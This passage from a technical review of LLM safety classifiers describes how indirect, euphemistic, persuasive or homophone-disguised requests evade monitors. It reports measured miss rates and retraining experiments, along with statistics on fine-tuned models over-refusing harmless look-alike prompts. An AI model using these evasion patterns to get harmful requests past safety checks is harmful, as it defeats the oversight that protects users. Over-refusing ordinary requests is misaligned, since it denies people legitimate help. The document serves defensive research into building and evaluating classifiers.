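Karne also tested three monitors that read Gemma's internal activity instead of the text. One of them, Latent Guard, compares that activity with the averages for harmful and for harmless requests. The monitors caught only 21% to 24% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Gemma's internal signs of harm also weakened as the wording softened, which probably helps explain why Gemma answered these requests and why the monitors missed most of them.

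Combining monitors helped little because they tended to miss the same requests. The best pair missed 163 of the 344 requests when either monitor could flag a request and their combined false positive rate was 1%, slightly more than gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. Averaging the scores of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard reduced the number missed to 133, but averaging the scores of any of the other 20 pairs did not beat the best single monitor.

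*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found a similar overlap for requests with persuasive framing, such as a claim of expertise or an argument for why the model should help. Three language models answered 366, 411 and 568 such requests that both Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 missed. These counts may be somewhat high, because the study identified refusals by stock phrases and could have counted refusals worded differently as answers.

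To test whether blunt wording itself affects the verdict, Karne changed Qwen3Guard's internal activity while leaving the text of the request alone. If $h$ is the activity at one layer of the network, the changed activity is

$$h' = h + \alpha s\,\hat{e}$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is the average direction in which the activity moves when an indirect request becomes blunt, and $s$ is the average distance it moves. Setting $\alpha = 1$ therefore simulates a full change from indirect to blunt wording.

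Without the change, Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. It flagged 91% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and all at $\alpha = 1$. Changes of the same size in random directions had almost no effect. When Karne calculated the direction from harmless requests alone, a full step still raised the share flagged to 96%, so Qwen3Guard seems to treat bluntness as a sign of harm. This is a single test on one classifier, and Karne describes the result as consistent with that explanation rather than proof of it.

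### Training on the same request in several wordings

Karne next tried to train this dependence out of Qwen3Guard, using 450 of the requests for training and 197 for testing. Gemma answered the indirect version of 105 of the test requests. The paper calls a request written at all three levels a ladder.

The table compares seven versions of the classifier, each at a false positive rate of 1% on WildChat. The results for the six retrained versions are averages over three training runs. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "how do I kill a Python process". The last two columns give recall on 24 sets of harmful requests from other sources and on the persuasive ones among them.

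| Training data | Recall on answered indirect requests | Indirect harmless requests flagged | XSTest prompts flagged | Recall, 24 outside sets | Recall, persuasive requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched) | 23.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44.2% | 8.1% |
| Original harmful requests | 42.2% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Originals and OR-Bench | 3.5% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| Harmful ladders | 97.8% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64.0% | 58.3% |
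| Harmful and harmless ladders | 88.9% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55.3% | 36.1% |
| Both ladders and OR-Bench | 91.4% | 1.6% or 2.1% | 8.3% | 44.1% | 3.5% |
| Both ladders, matched negatives and distillation | 87.6% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52.4% | 23.4% |

The paper gives two figures for one of the cells, but both are low.

Training on the original harmful requests, alongside ordinary harmless prompts, raised recall on indirect requests from 24% to 42%. After this training, the classifier also flagged about 34 of the 250 XSTest prompts, up from one. Alarming words appeared almost only in the harmful half of the training data, so the classifier learned to treat the words themselves as harmful.

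Replacing the original harmful requests with ladders, which contain three wordings of each request, raised recall to 98%. Both versions trained on 1,350 harmful rows for the same number of steps, but the version without ladders repeated 450 requests three times. The improvement must therefore come from the new wordings rather than from extra training.

But the classifier now flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, because all the indirect text in its training data was labelled harmful. It still flagged only 0.7% of harmless requests in their original wording, so a test on ordinary traffic wouldn't have revealed the problem. Length may also have contributed, since the median length was 46 tokens for the indirect versions and 20 for the direct ones.

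Karne then replaced the ordinary harmless prompts with harmless ladders, made by rewriting 450 harmless requests at the same three levels. This cut false positives on indirect text to 1.1%, while recall on indirect requests fell only to 89%. Recall on the outside sets fell from 64% to 55%. Those sets contain only harmful requests, so part of the earlier score may have come from flagging indirect wording in general.

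OR-Bench is a public collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Adding 1,350 of its prompts to the two ladders reduced XSTest false positives by only about one point. It also erased the gain on the outside sets and cut recall on persuasive requests from 36% to 3.5%. A classifier trained on the original wordings and OR-Bench, without any ladders, caught only 3.5% of the indirect requests.

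OR-Bench prompts discuss sensitive subjects in indirect language and are all labelled safe. Persuasive attacks use similar language, so the classifier probably learned to pass them too.

The version with OR-Bench also trained for twice as many steps, but the extra steps probably didn't cause the damage. Another version used the same number of rows, with different harmless examples in place of OR-Bench, and still caught 53% of requests in the outside sets.

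In the version with ladders and OR-Bench, recall on Karne's own indirect requests stayed at 91% while recall on persuasive requests fell sharply. The same model rewrote both the training and test requests, so the classifier may have learned that model's style of indirectness.

**Matched negatives with distillation.** To reduce the remaining false positives, Karne made another harmless ladder from 450 requests with alarming words. The last version in the table trained on this as well, with an extra penalty for changing the classifier's verdict on harmless text. This use of an older model's outputs as a training target is called distillation. For each example, the loss is

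$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) + w\,\mathbb{1}[\text{harmless}]\sum_k s_k \log\frac{s_k}{t_k}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the correct label $y$. The second applies only to harmless examples and compares the new classifier's probabilities for its three verdicts, $s_k$, with the untouched classifier's, $t_k$. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The weight $w$ was 1.

Suppose the original classifier gives a harmless request probabilities of 0.98 for safe, 0.01 for unsafe and 0.01 for controversial. If retraining changes these to 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the ordinary loss is 0.36 and the penalty adds 0.59.

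The false positive rate on XSTest fell from 9.4% to 4.8%. Recall on adversarial requests in the outside sets rose from 69% to 74%, but recall on persuasive requests fell from 36% to 23%. A version with the extra ladder but no distillation had an XSTest false positive rate of 6.8%, so both changes may have helped, but the confidence intervals overlap because there are only 250 prompts.

Increasing the number of requests with alarming words from 450 to 1,500 brought no further improvement. This suggests that the training data needs some examples of the missing combination of style and label, but that adding more of them helps little.

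### What the operator gains from the extra training

Loosening the threshold alone could have achieved some of the improvement on the outside sets. At a false positive rate of 2% on WildChat, the original classifier caught 53% of those requests, about the same as the distilled version caught at 1%. It also flagged only 1.6% of XSTest prompts. But the looser threshold would cause about 10,000 more false alarms per million harmless requests.

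The benefit on indirect requests is much harder to get by accepting more false positives. At a false positive rate of 10%, the original classifier caught only 68% of these requests, while the distilled version caught 88% at a rate of 1%.

Karne repeated the main comparisons on Llama Guard 3 and found the same pattern. Recall on indirect requests rose from 5% to 41% after training on the original wordings, to 99% with harmful ladders, and to 90% with ladders under both labels. False positives on alarming words were a bigger problem than with Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard 3 flagged 1.6% of XSTest prompts before any training, 30% after training with ladders under both labels, and 13% after training with matched negatives and distillation.

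Karne concludes that a classifier learns to use a style as a shortcut when that style appears under only one label, so every style needs both harmful and harmless examples. Sangfor's system already generates both for each new disguise. Adding plainly worded examples of both kinds would also make sense, so that the classifier doesn't depend on the disguise.

The experiments cover only single requests in English, from public benchmarks rather than flagged traffic. The rewriting model refused to rewrite 29 requests, mostly about biology, and Karne excluded them. The results may therefore provide little evidence about indirectly worded requests in biology, one of the areas where a missed request could do the most damage.

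### Generated disguises in Chinese

In *CHILLGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a Chinese classifier on a wider range of disguises. They collected 46,742 real prompts from institutions' production systems and used them as seeds for 109,312 rewritten examples. They rewrote harmful prompts using homophones, irony, academic-sounding language, and allusions to proverbs, history or literature. These allusions are the closest the study comes to metaphor. The rewritten prompts make up about 19% of the training set.

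Removing the rewriting lowered F1 at all three model sizes:

| Model size | Without rewriting | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 75.81 | 82.72 |
| 4B | 84.78 | 89.43 |
| 8B | 85.30 | 89.77 |

Yu and colleagues don't report replacing the examples they removed, so some of the gain may come from a larger training set. About 62% of the test set came from the same rewriting process, and only 2.3% was original production prompts. The paper gives no separate score for those original prompts, so it's unclear how much the rewriting helped with requests people actually sent.

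Harmful and harmless prompts were also rewritten in different ways. The harmful ones were given allusions, irony and homophones, while the harmless ones were given changes such as a different tense, extra detail or a made-up citation. A classifier could therefore learn that irony or allusion means harm, and doing so would raise its score on a test set built the same way. Ordinary jokes and harmless literary allusions would make a useful extra test.

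After the initial training, Yu and colleagues had a generator write four more variants of each training example. They told it to use subtle wording under both labels, which should reduce this problem. Adding the variants raised the 8B model's F1 from 78.87 to 84.42. They then trained the generator to favor well-written examples that the classifier got wrong, replaced the first variants with new ones and retrained the classifier from scratch, which raised F1 to 89.77.

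If the generator produced the same number of variants in both rounds, extra volume can't explain the second gain. The new examples probably helped because they targeted the classifier's errors, although those errors were on generated prompts, not prompts that people had flagged in deployment.

The results on other test sets are encouraging, but they don't measure performance on disguised requests separately. On ChineseSafe, a public set of Chinese prompts, the 8B version of CHILLGuard scored 77.44, compared with 59.82 for the same-size Qwen3Guard on its stricter setting. CHILLGuard was designed around Chinese regulations, so better coverage of the policy may explain much of that difference.

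### Training for consistent verdicts

Both of these methods need labels. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, instead train a classifier to give similar scores to different wordings of the same answer, without using labels. A language model writes paraphrases and checks that they keep the meaning. If the classifier gives the $n$ versions safety scores $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the training loss is

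$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i - \hat{p}|$$

where $\hat{p}$ is a shared target calculated from the scores. Suppose five versions of a harmful answer have safety scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95. The mean is 0.52, so using it as the target would push all five versions just over the line into "safe".

To avoid this, Pinneri and Louizos convert the scores to log-odds and check whether a few unusually high or low ones skew the distribution. If the high scores form the longer tail, the target is the 25th percentile, which is 0.25 here. If the low scores do, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is the 40th percentile, which leans slightly towards "unsafe".

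An ablation on three families of classifier supports using the skew-based target. Among the larger models, training towards this target raised accuracy on a separate safety benchmark by about 2.8%, while training towards the mean lowered it by about 0.7% and training towards the median lowered it by about 0.6%. Training towards the mean did make verdicts more consistent, but partly by pushing nearly all scores towards "safe".

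With the skew-based target, the average rate at which rewording changed the verdict fell from 44.5% to 24.7% for the larger Llama Guard 3 model and from 27.9% to 9.1% for the larger Granite Guardian model. Each figure averages the rates for three groups of answers, those the classifier originally scored as clearly safe, clearly unsafe and in between. The figures are therefore much higher than the rate for typical answers, most of which the classifiers scored as clearly safe.

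Pinneri and Louizos also tested styles that the classifiers hadn't trained on, including Shakespearean English, legal language and pirate talk. After training, all six models changed their verdicts on clearly unsafe answers less often, but three changed their verdicts on clearly safe answers more often. The larger Granite Guardian model changed its verdict on 26.9% of the clearly safe answers, up from 18.9% before training. The training therefore made some false positives in unusual styles more common.

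Consistency training can't correct an error that the classifier makes on every paraphrase of a text. If the classifier scores every paraphrase of a harmful text as safe, the training target is also "safe", and training reinforces the mistake. A confirmed label on a flagged case would prevent this. The experiments cover natural changes of wording in answers, not requests written to get past a classifier, so they are only indirect evidence about disguised requests.

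### Flagged data, order and volume

Flagged cases clearly help an operator learn which disguises people are using, but none of these experiments tests whether they are better than other harmful examples as training data or as seeds for it. Karne started from benchmarks, and Yu and colleagues don't describe their production prompts as known classifier errors. Ming and colleagues did start from flagged cases, and their classifier improved on disguised requests, but they didn't compare it with one trained on the same number of examples from another source.

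The experiments don't test the order of training examples either. The nearest evidence is still MrGuard's small and uncertain gain from its curriculum.

The experiments rule out only one of the three explanations, training volume, since Karne's original wordings and harmful ladders had the same amount of training. Part of the gain from harmful ladders depended on treating indirectness as harmful, so the version with ladders under both labels is a better guide to what an operator could use.

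There is even less evidence on metaphor, because none of these studies gives it a separate score. Karne's indirect versions mix euphemism, fiction, hypothetical questions and innocent-sounding pretexts. CHILLGuard reports results by category of harm rather than by method of disguise. A classifier could do well on both tests by learning to recognize pretexts and euphemisms while still missing most metaphors.

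Karne has released the rewritten requests and the original classifiers' scores. Researchers could sort the 647 indirect versions by type of disguise and calculate recall for each type without running the classifiers again. If few of the versions are metaphors, researchers would need new metaphorical requests, as well as harmless metaphors on the same subjects to measure false positives.

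## Overfitting to flagged cases

A retrained classifier can score well on the kind of request it trained on and get worse at others, as happened when Karne added OR-Bench to the training data. Four different failures can produce this pattern. Suppose an operator retrains a classifier on flagged requests for fake hotel reviews:

| Failure | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing near-duplicates | It catches fake hotel reviews but misses fake restaurant reviews | Recall is high on the flagged cases and their variants, but much lower on cases collected later |
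| Learning a shortcut | It blocks anything in the voice of a hotel guest | The verdict changes when the style changes but the meaning doesn't |
| Over-blocking | It blocks honest reviews and advice on how to spot fake ones | The false positive rate rises, especially on harmless look-alikes |
| Forgetting | It no longer catches some phishing emails | Results get worse on test sets for older harms |

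Over-blocking often happens because the classifier has learned a shortcut, such as blocking any text written in the voice of a hotel guest. Honest reviews then score as high as fake ones, and no threshold can separate them. Over-blocking can also happen when a training batch contains too many harmful examples, which pushes all scores up. Raising the threshold fixes this with little loss of recall. To tell the two causes apart, the operator can set the old and new versions to the same false positive rate on honest reviews and compare their recall on fake ones. If the new version catches fewer fake reviews, it has become worse at distinguishing them from honest ones.

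If recall on new cases drops a month after release, the classifier may have memorized the old cases, or people may have started disguising content differently. Forgetting is easier to identify than memorization because the older test sets stay the same. It can also be severe. When Pinterest replayed only a model's known errors in training, the model ranked items worse than chance.

### Earlier research on adversarial data

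Around 2020, researchers studied a similar practice called adversarial data collection, in which people write examples that a model gets wrong and developers train on them. As with flagged cases, a model's errors determine what goes into the training set, but the examples come from paid workers or researchers instead of users.

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to online hate speech and is the closest of these studies to content safety. Over four rounds, trained annotators wrote and labelled about 40,000 entries, 54% of them hateful. Models trained on later rounds did better on test sets and were harder for annotators to trick. They also did better on HateCheck, a suite of functional tests for hate speech detection, which suggests they had learned more than the annotators' latest tricks.

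An experiment on question answering was less encouraging. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowd workers to three groups and asked them to write five questions about each short Wikipedia passage they were given. One group earned a bonus for each question that BERT got wrong, and another for each question that ELECTRA got wrong. The third group wrote questions without a model.

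Training on adversarial questions usually improved results on adversarial test sets from earlier research. RoBERTa scored 6 to 9 percentage points higher on these sets than a version trained on standard questions. But adversarial training usually gave worse results on 12 datasets from other sources. BERT did significantly better on 9 of the 12 when trained on standard questions.

The table shows the percentage of BERT's answers that matched exactly on two of those datasets. Each training set contains about 11,300 questions on the same passages. The columns marked "mixed" show results after adding 23,100 ordinary questions from an existing dataset.

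| Training questions | BioASQ | BioASQ, mixed | TriviaQA | TriviaQA, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, only those that fooled BERT | 23.5 | 31.7 | 16.1 | 21.9 |
| Adversarial, chosen at random | 30.3 | 34.9 | 24.7 | 28.6 |
| Standard | 35.1 | 38.8 | 28.6 | 30.9 |

Training only on questions that had fooled BERT gave the worst results, which suggests a risk for operators who train only on confirmed errors. One likely reason is that these questions included few of the kinds BERT already handled well. In evaluation sets of equal size, 148 standard questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. Adding ordinary questions to the training data closed part of the gap.

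Wrong labels may also have contributed. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and a question with a wrong answer in the key looks like one that fooled the model. The questions counted as fooling the model therefore probably include more wrong labels than the others.

Kaushik and colleagues compared single rounds of data collection. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports 20 rounds on a narrower task, judging whether a statement follows from a paragraph. The study used only ten paragraphs, so a model could improve quickly from round to round. In each round, workers wrote 550 statements without a model, 550 against a fixed model and 550 against a model retrained after every round. At least three other people labelled each statement.

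For the first four rounds, models trained on standard statements were the most accurate. By round 20, models trained on adversarial statements written against the retrained model were the most accurate, at 84.4%. They made 26% fewer errors than models trained on standard statements, which implies about 79% accuracy for the standard data. The test set was nearly 1,000 examples that experts wrote about the same paragraphs without a model. The adversarial statements were also more varied and contained fewer of the surface clues that let a model guess the label.

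Some of this advantage was specific to the model the workers had tried to fool. When Wallace and colleagues trained a different model on the same data, it reached 85.8% accuracy with the adversarial statements and 83.1% with the standard ones. On two test sets with other texts, all the trained models did about as well as the model they started from, so the extra rounds had no clear benefit beyond the ten paragraphs.

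These experiments suggest that hard examples help mainly with the material they cover, and help more after many rounds. An operator with its first 30 flagged cases of a new threat is closer to the early rounds, when standard examples worked better, so it has reason to include ordinary examples of the new topic or disguise as well as the ones the classifier missed.

### Training on the hardest prompts

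More recent evidence about over-blocking comes from training the language model that writes the answers, not a classifier. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, took 5,000 harmful prompts in jailbreak form from a public collection, WildJailbreak. They had the model answer each prompt 64 times, and three safety classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful. A prompt's difficulty is

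$$h(p) = \frac{\text{harmful answers to } p}{64}$$

They kept only prompts with $0 < h(p) < 1$, because a prompt with only harmful answers has no safe one to use as a training target, and the model already handles a prompt with no harmful answers. This left 2,388 prompts for an 8-billion-parameter model and 2,488 for a 3-billion-parameter one. They then trained each model on the hardest half of its prompts, paired with its own safe answers, and compared this with training on a random half.

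In the table, "attacks" is the share of WildJailbreak's test prompts that got a harmful answer. "Look-alikes" is the share of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks that the model refused, and "ordinary" is the share of ordinary harmless prompts it refused.

| Training | 8B: attacks | 8B: look-alikes | 8B: ordinary | 3B: attacks | 3B: look-alikes | 3B: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
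| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Training on harmful prompts alone cut successful attacks to 1–3%, but it also raised refusals from 14–22% to 74–94% on two sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Both models trained this way also refused about a third to a half of ordinary harmless prompts. Training on the same number of ordinary prompts had a much smaller effect, so fine-tuning by itself doesn't explain the increase in refusals.

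Difficulty doesn't explain the rise in refusals either, because training on the random half raised them almost as much as training on the hardest half. More likely, the models learned to refuse the jailbreak form itself because every training prompt in that form was harmful. Adding an equal number of harmless look-alikes, paired with helpful answers, reduced refusals, but they stayed well above their original level.

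Once the training data included look-alikes, choosing the hardest prompts reduced successful attacks by about 3 percentage points compared with choosing at random, but raised refusals of the look-alikes in the table by 14 to 19 points. It's hard to say whether this is an improvement, because a model that writes answers has no threshold to adjust. With a classifier, the operator could set both versions to the same false positive rate and compare their recall. Gupta and colleagues also report only one random seed, and they trained on the hardest prompts in descending order of difficulty, so chance or ordering could explain some of the gap.

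The gains also transferred unevenly to WildGuardMix, a separate collection of prompts. The 8B model originally gave harmful answers to 3.2% of the attacks in it. That rate fell to 2.9% after training on the hardest half with look-alikes, but rose to 4.4% with the random half. The 3B model improved more, from 6.5% to 1.8% with the hardest half and 3.8% with the random half. For the larger model, the mixed training therefore helped mostly with attacks like those it had trained on.

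Retraining a classifier only on flagged attacks would carry a similar risk, but of false positives rather than refusals. For example, of Sangfor's four retrained gambling classifiers, the one trained only on hard examples had the highest false positive rate. An operator can reduce this risk by adding harmless examples in the same form as the attacks, but should measure how much over-blocking remains.

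### Scores on threats the classifier hasn't trained on

Most tests of a retrained classifier cover the threats it was just trained on. Ming and colleagues also tested each version of Sangfor's classifier on threats it hadn't trained on yet. For each threat, the table gives the F1 of the original version and of the last version before training on that threat. The final column gives the F1 of a classifier that blocks everything, calculated from the size of each test set.

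| Threat | Version 0 | Last version before training | Blocking everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| False territorial claims | 21.56 | 24.62 (version 1) | 69.4 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 60.96 | 70.00 (version 2) | 82.1 |
| Help with gambling | 52.42 | 59.97 (version 3) | 64.2 |
| Role-play | 84.13 | 87.33 (version 4) | 79.7 |
| Mathematical symbols | 57.95 | 68.67 (version 5) | 62.4 |

All five scores rose, which is a good sign, because a classifier that had only memorized the flagged cases would be unlikely to improve on threats it had never trained on. But on three of the five, blocking everything would still have scored higher. Without recall and false positive rates, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from better telling harmful requests from harmless ones and how much came from blocking more.

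Mathematical symbols are the most informative case because the classifier went through five rounds without training on them. Its score on them dropped slightly in the first round, then rose in each of the next four. Results were less steady on a separate set of harmful requests in symbolic logic. Recall on that set, calculated from F1, rose from about 56% to 64% in the first round, fell to 55% in the second and reached 63% in the fifth.

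The fifth round, on role-play, also shows that scores on trained threats can be misleading. Ordinary retraining raised the score on mathematical symbols from 66.61 to 73.19. The corrective stage then lowered it to 68.67 but improved the scores on all five threats that the classifier had trained on, so an operator who checked only those five would have missed the drop.

One such case shows that improvement on every trained threat doesn't guarantee improvement on an untrained one, but it doesn't show that corrective training usually fails to improve performance on untrained threats. In the first round, a corrective stage raised the score on dangerous safety advice from 69.35 to 71.29, although that threat was also untrained at the time.

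Chance may also explain some of the drop. With 910 test cases, an F1 near 70 has a 95% margin of error of roughly 3.5 points, depending on the mix of errors. The margin is usually smaller when two versions are compared on the same cases, but calculating it would require the verdicts on individual cases. Measuring how much the score varies between training runs would require repeated runs.

Sangfor's release rule couldn't have detected the drop, because it covers only the new threat and the ones before it. An operator could keep one known disguise out of training and test every version of the classifier on it. A rarely used disguise would be best, since the classifier will stay weaker against the one left out.

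### How near-duplicates inflate recall

Testing on a held-out threat measures how far the classifier generalizes, but an operator also needs to know how well it handles new cases of the threat it trained on. The usual method is to set aside some examples for testing. The test can be almost worthless if the operator sets them aside after expansion.

Suppose an operator expands 40 flagged cases into 4,000 variants, 100 from each, and sets aside a random fifth. On average, each test variant will then have about 79 siblings in the training set. The operator tests the classifier on 400 of these harmful variants, along with 100 harmful requests from new sources:

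| Test requests | Number | Caught before retraining | Caught after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates of training examples | 400 | 200 | 392 |
| Requests from new sources | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 500 | 250 (50%) | 452 (90.4%) |

Recall seems to have risen by 40 percentage points. On requests from new sources, which are closer to what the classifier will meet after release, it rose by only 10. If near-duplicates make up a share $d$ of the harmful test requests, the measured recall is

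$$R = d\,R_{\text{dup}} + (1-d)\,R_{\text{new}}$$

With $d = 0.8$, $R_{\text{dup}} = 0.98$ and $R_{\text{new}} = 0.60$, this gives the 90.4% in the table. A larger $d$ would raise this figure even if the classifier didn't change.

Deleting test examples worded like training examples removes some near-duplicates, but it tends to miss rewritten versions of the same request. A strict filter can also remove independent requests that happen to look alike. It's safer to keep everything from one flagged case on the same side of the split.

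Related requests also make a test less precise than its size suggests. If the 100 requests from new sources belong to five attack campaigns, sets of related attempts by the same people or from the same template, the classifier may catch nearly all of one campaign and miss nearly all of another. A standard correction for groups of equal size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of requests, $m$ is the number in each campaign, and $\rho$ measures how similar the results are within a campaign, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With $n = 100$, $m = 20$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the test is about as informative as 10 independent requests. The estimated recall of 60% could easily be off by 30 points, and adding campaigns would improve the estimate much more than adding requests from the same five.

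### Splitting by campaign and time

The operator should therefore split the flagged cases before generating any variants. The split can take account of both the campaign and the date, as in this invented example with training data up to the end of May:

| Campaigns | First seen | Use |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | March to May | Training, including generated variants |
| D | April | Testing on a separate campaign from the same period |
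| E and F | June | Testing on campaigns that appeared after the training data |

If recall is high on campaigns A, B and C but low on D, the classifier has probably memorized details of the training campaigns. If recall is high on D but low on E and F, attacks may have changed since May. Several campaigns of each kind would make this diagnosis more reliable. A request from June that continues campaign A doesn't belong in the test set, even though it is new.

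In Uber's tests of Persona Guardrail, Pal and colleagues divide the examples before anyone uses them to revise the system. They keep each attack campaign on one side of the split, and they keep related conversations and near-duplicates together too. They also record where examples come from and limit how many any one source can contribute, so that a single persistent attacker can't dominate the test.

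Their way of labelling live traffic also helps. A stronger model labels each exchange without access to the guardrail's label. People then review the cases where the two labels differ and a sample of those where they match, in case both are wrong.

Pal and colleagues also checked for overfitting on their benchmark, PAGE. They divided it into three parts, used errors in one part to revise the written policy, and tested the revision on the next part. Accuracy rose from 91.9% to 96.1% after one revision and to 96.7% after two. When they tested a first revision on the full benchmark, including the errors that had prompted it, accuracy was 95.9%. The similar scores suggest that the revision did more than fix the errors they had seen.

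Each score in this check comes from a different part of the benchmark, so differences in difficulty could account for some of the change. Only 1,725 of the 2,076 main messages are unique, and templates produced many of the attacks. Pal and colleagues don't say whether they kept copies and messages from the same template in the same part for this experiment. If they didn't, near-duplicates may have inflated the later scores. They also don't describe a split by time, which would show how well a revised policy handles the next month's attacks.

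Ming and colleagues at Sangfor took the simpler precaution of keeping the 30 or more examples that started each update out of the test sets. They don't mention separating campaigns, so some test requests could come from the same people as the starting examples.

### Measuring false positives and recall

Flagged cases can't show how often the classifier blocks ordinary users, because somebody selected them as likely errors. The operator needs a random sample of live traffic, kept out of training, to measure that rate. People should label the sample without seeing the classifier's output, which might influence them.

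Estimating a low false positive rate precisely requires a large sample. With 10,000 harmless requests and a true rate of 1%, the operator can expect about 100 false positives and a 95% interval of roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the expected count is 10, and the interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

A random sample will contain few harmless requests that resemble the new disguise, so, as Karne's results showed, the operator needs a second set made up of such requests. The operator should report the rates for the two sets separately, because an average would hide over-blocking in the second.

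Finally, the old and new versions need the same false positive rate for a fair comparison of recall. In this invented example, both versions start with a threshold of 0.50:

| Version and threshold | Recall on later campaigns | False positive rate on random traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Old, 0.50 | 60% | 1% |
| New, 0.50 | 85% | 4% |
| New, 0.72 | 70% | 1% |

Retraining seems to add 25 points of recall at the same threshold, but it adds only 10 at the same false positive rate. The other 15 points come from blocking more requests, which also produces about 30,000 extra false positives per million harmless requests.

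The operator should choose the new threshold on one sample of harmless traffic and check it on another. A threshold chosen to flag exactly 1% of a small sample may flag a noticeably higher percentage of harmless live traffic.
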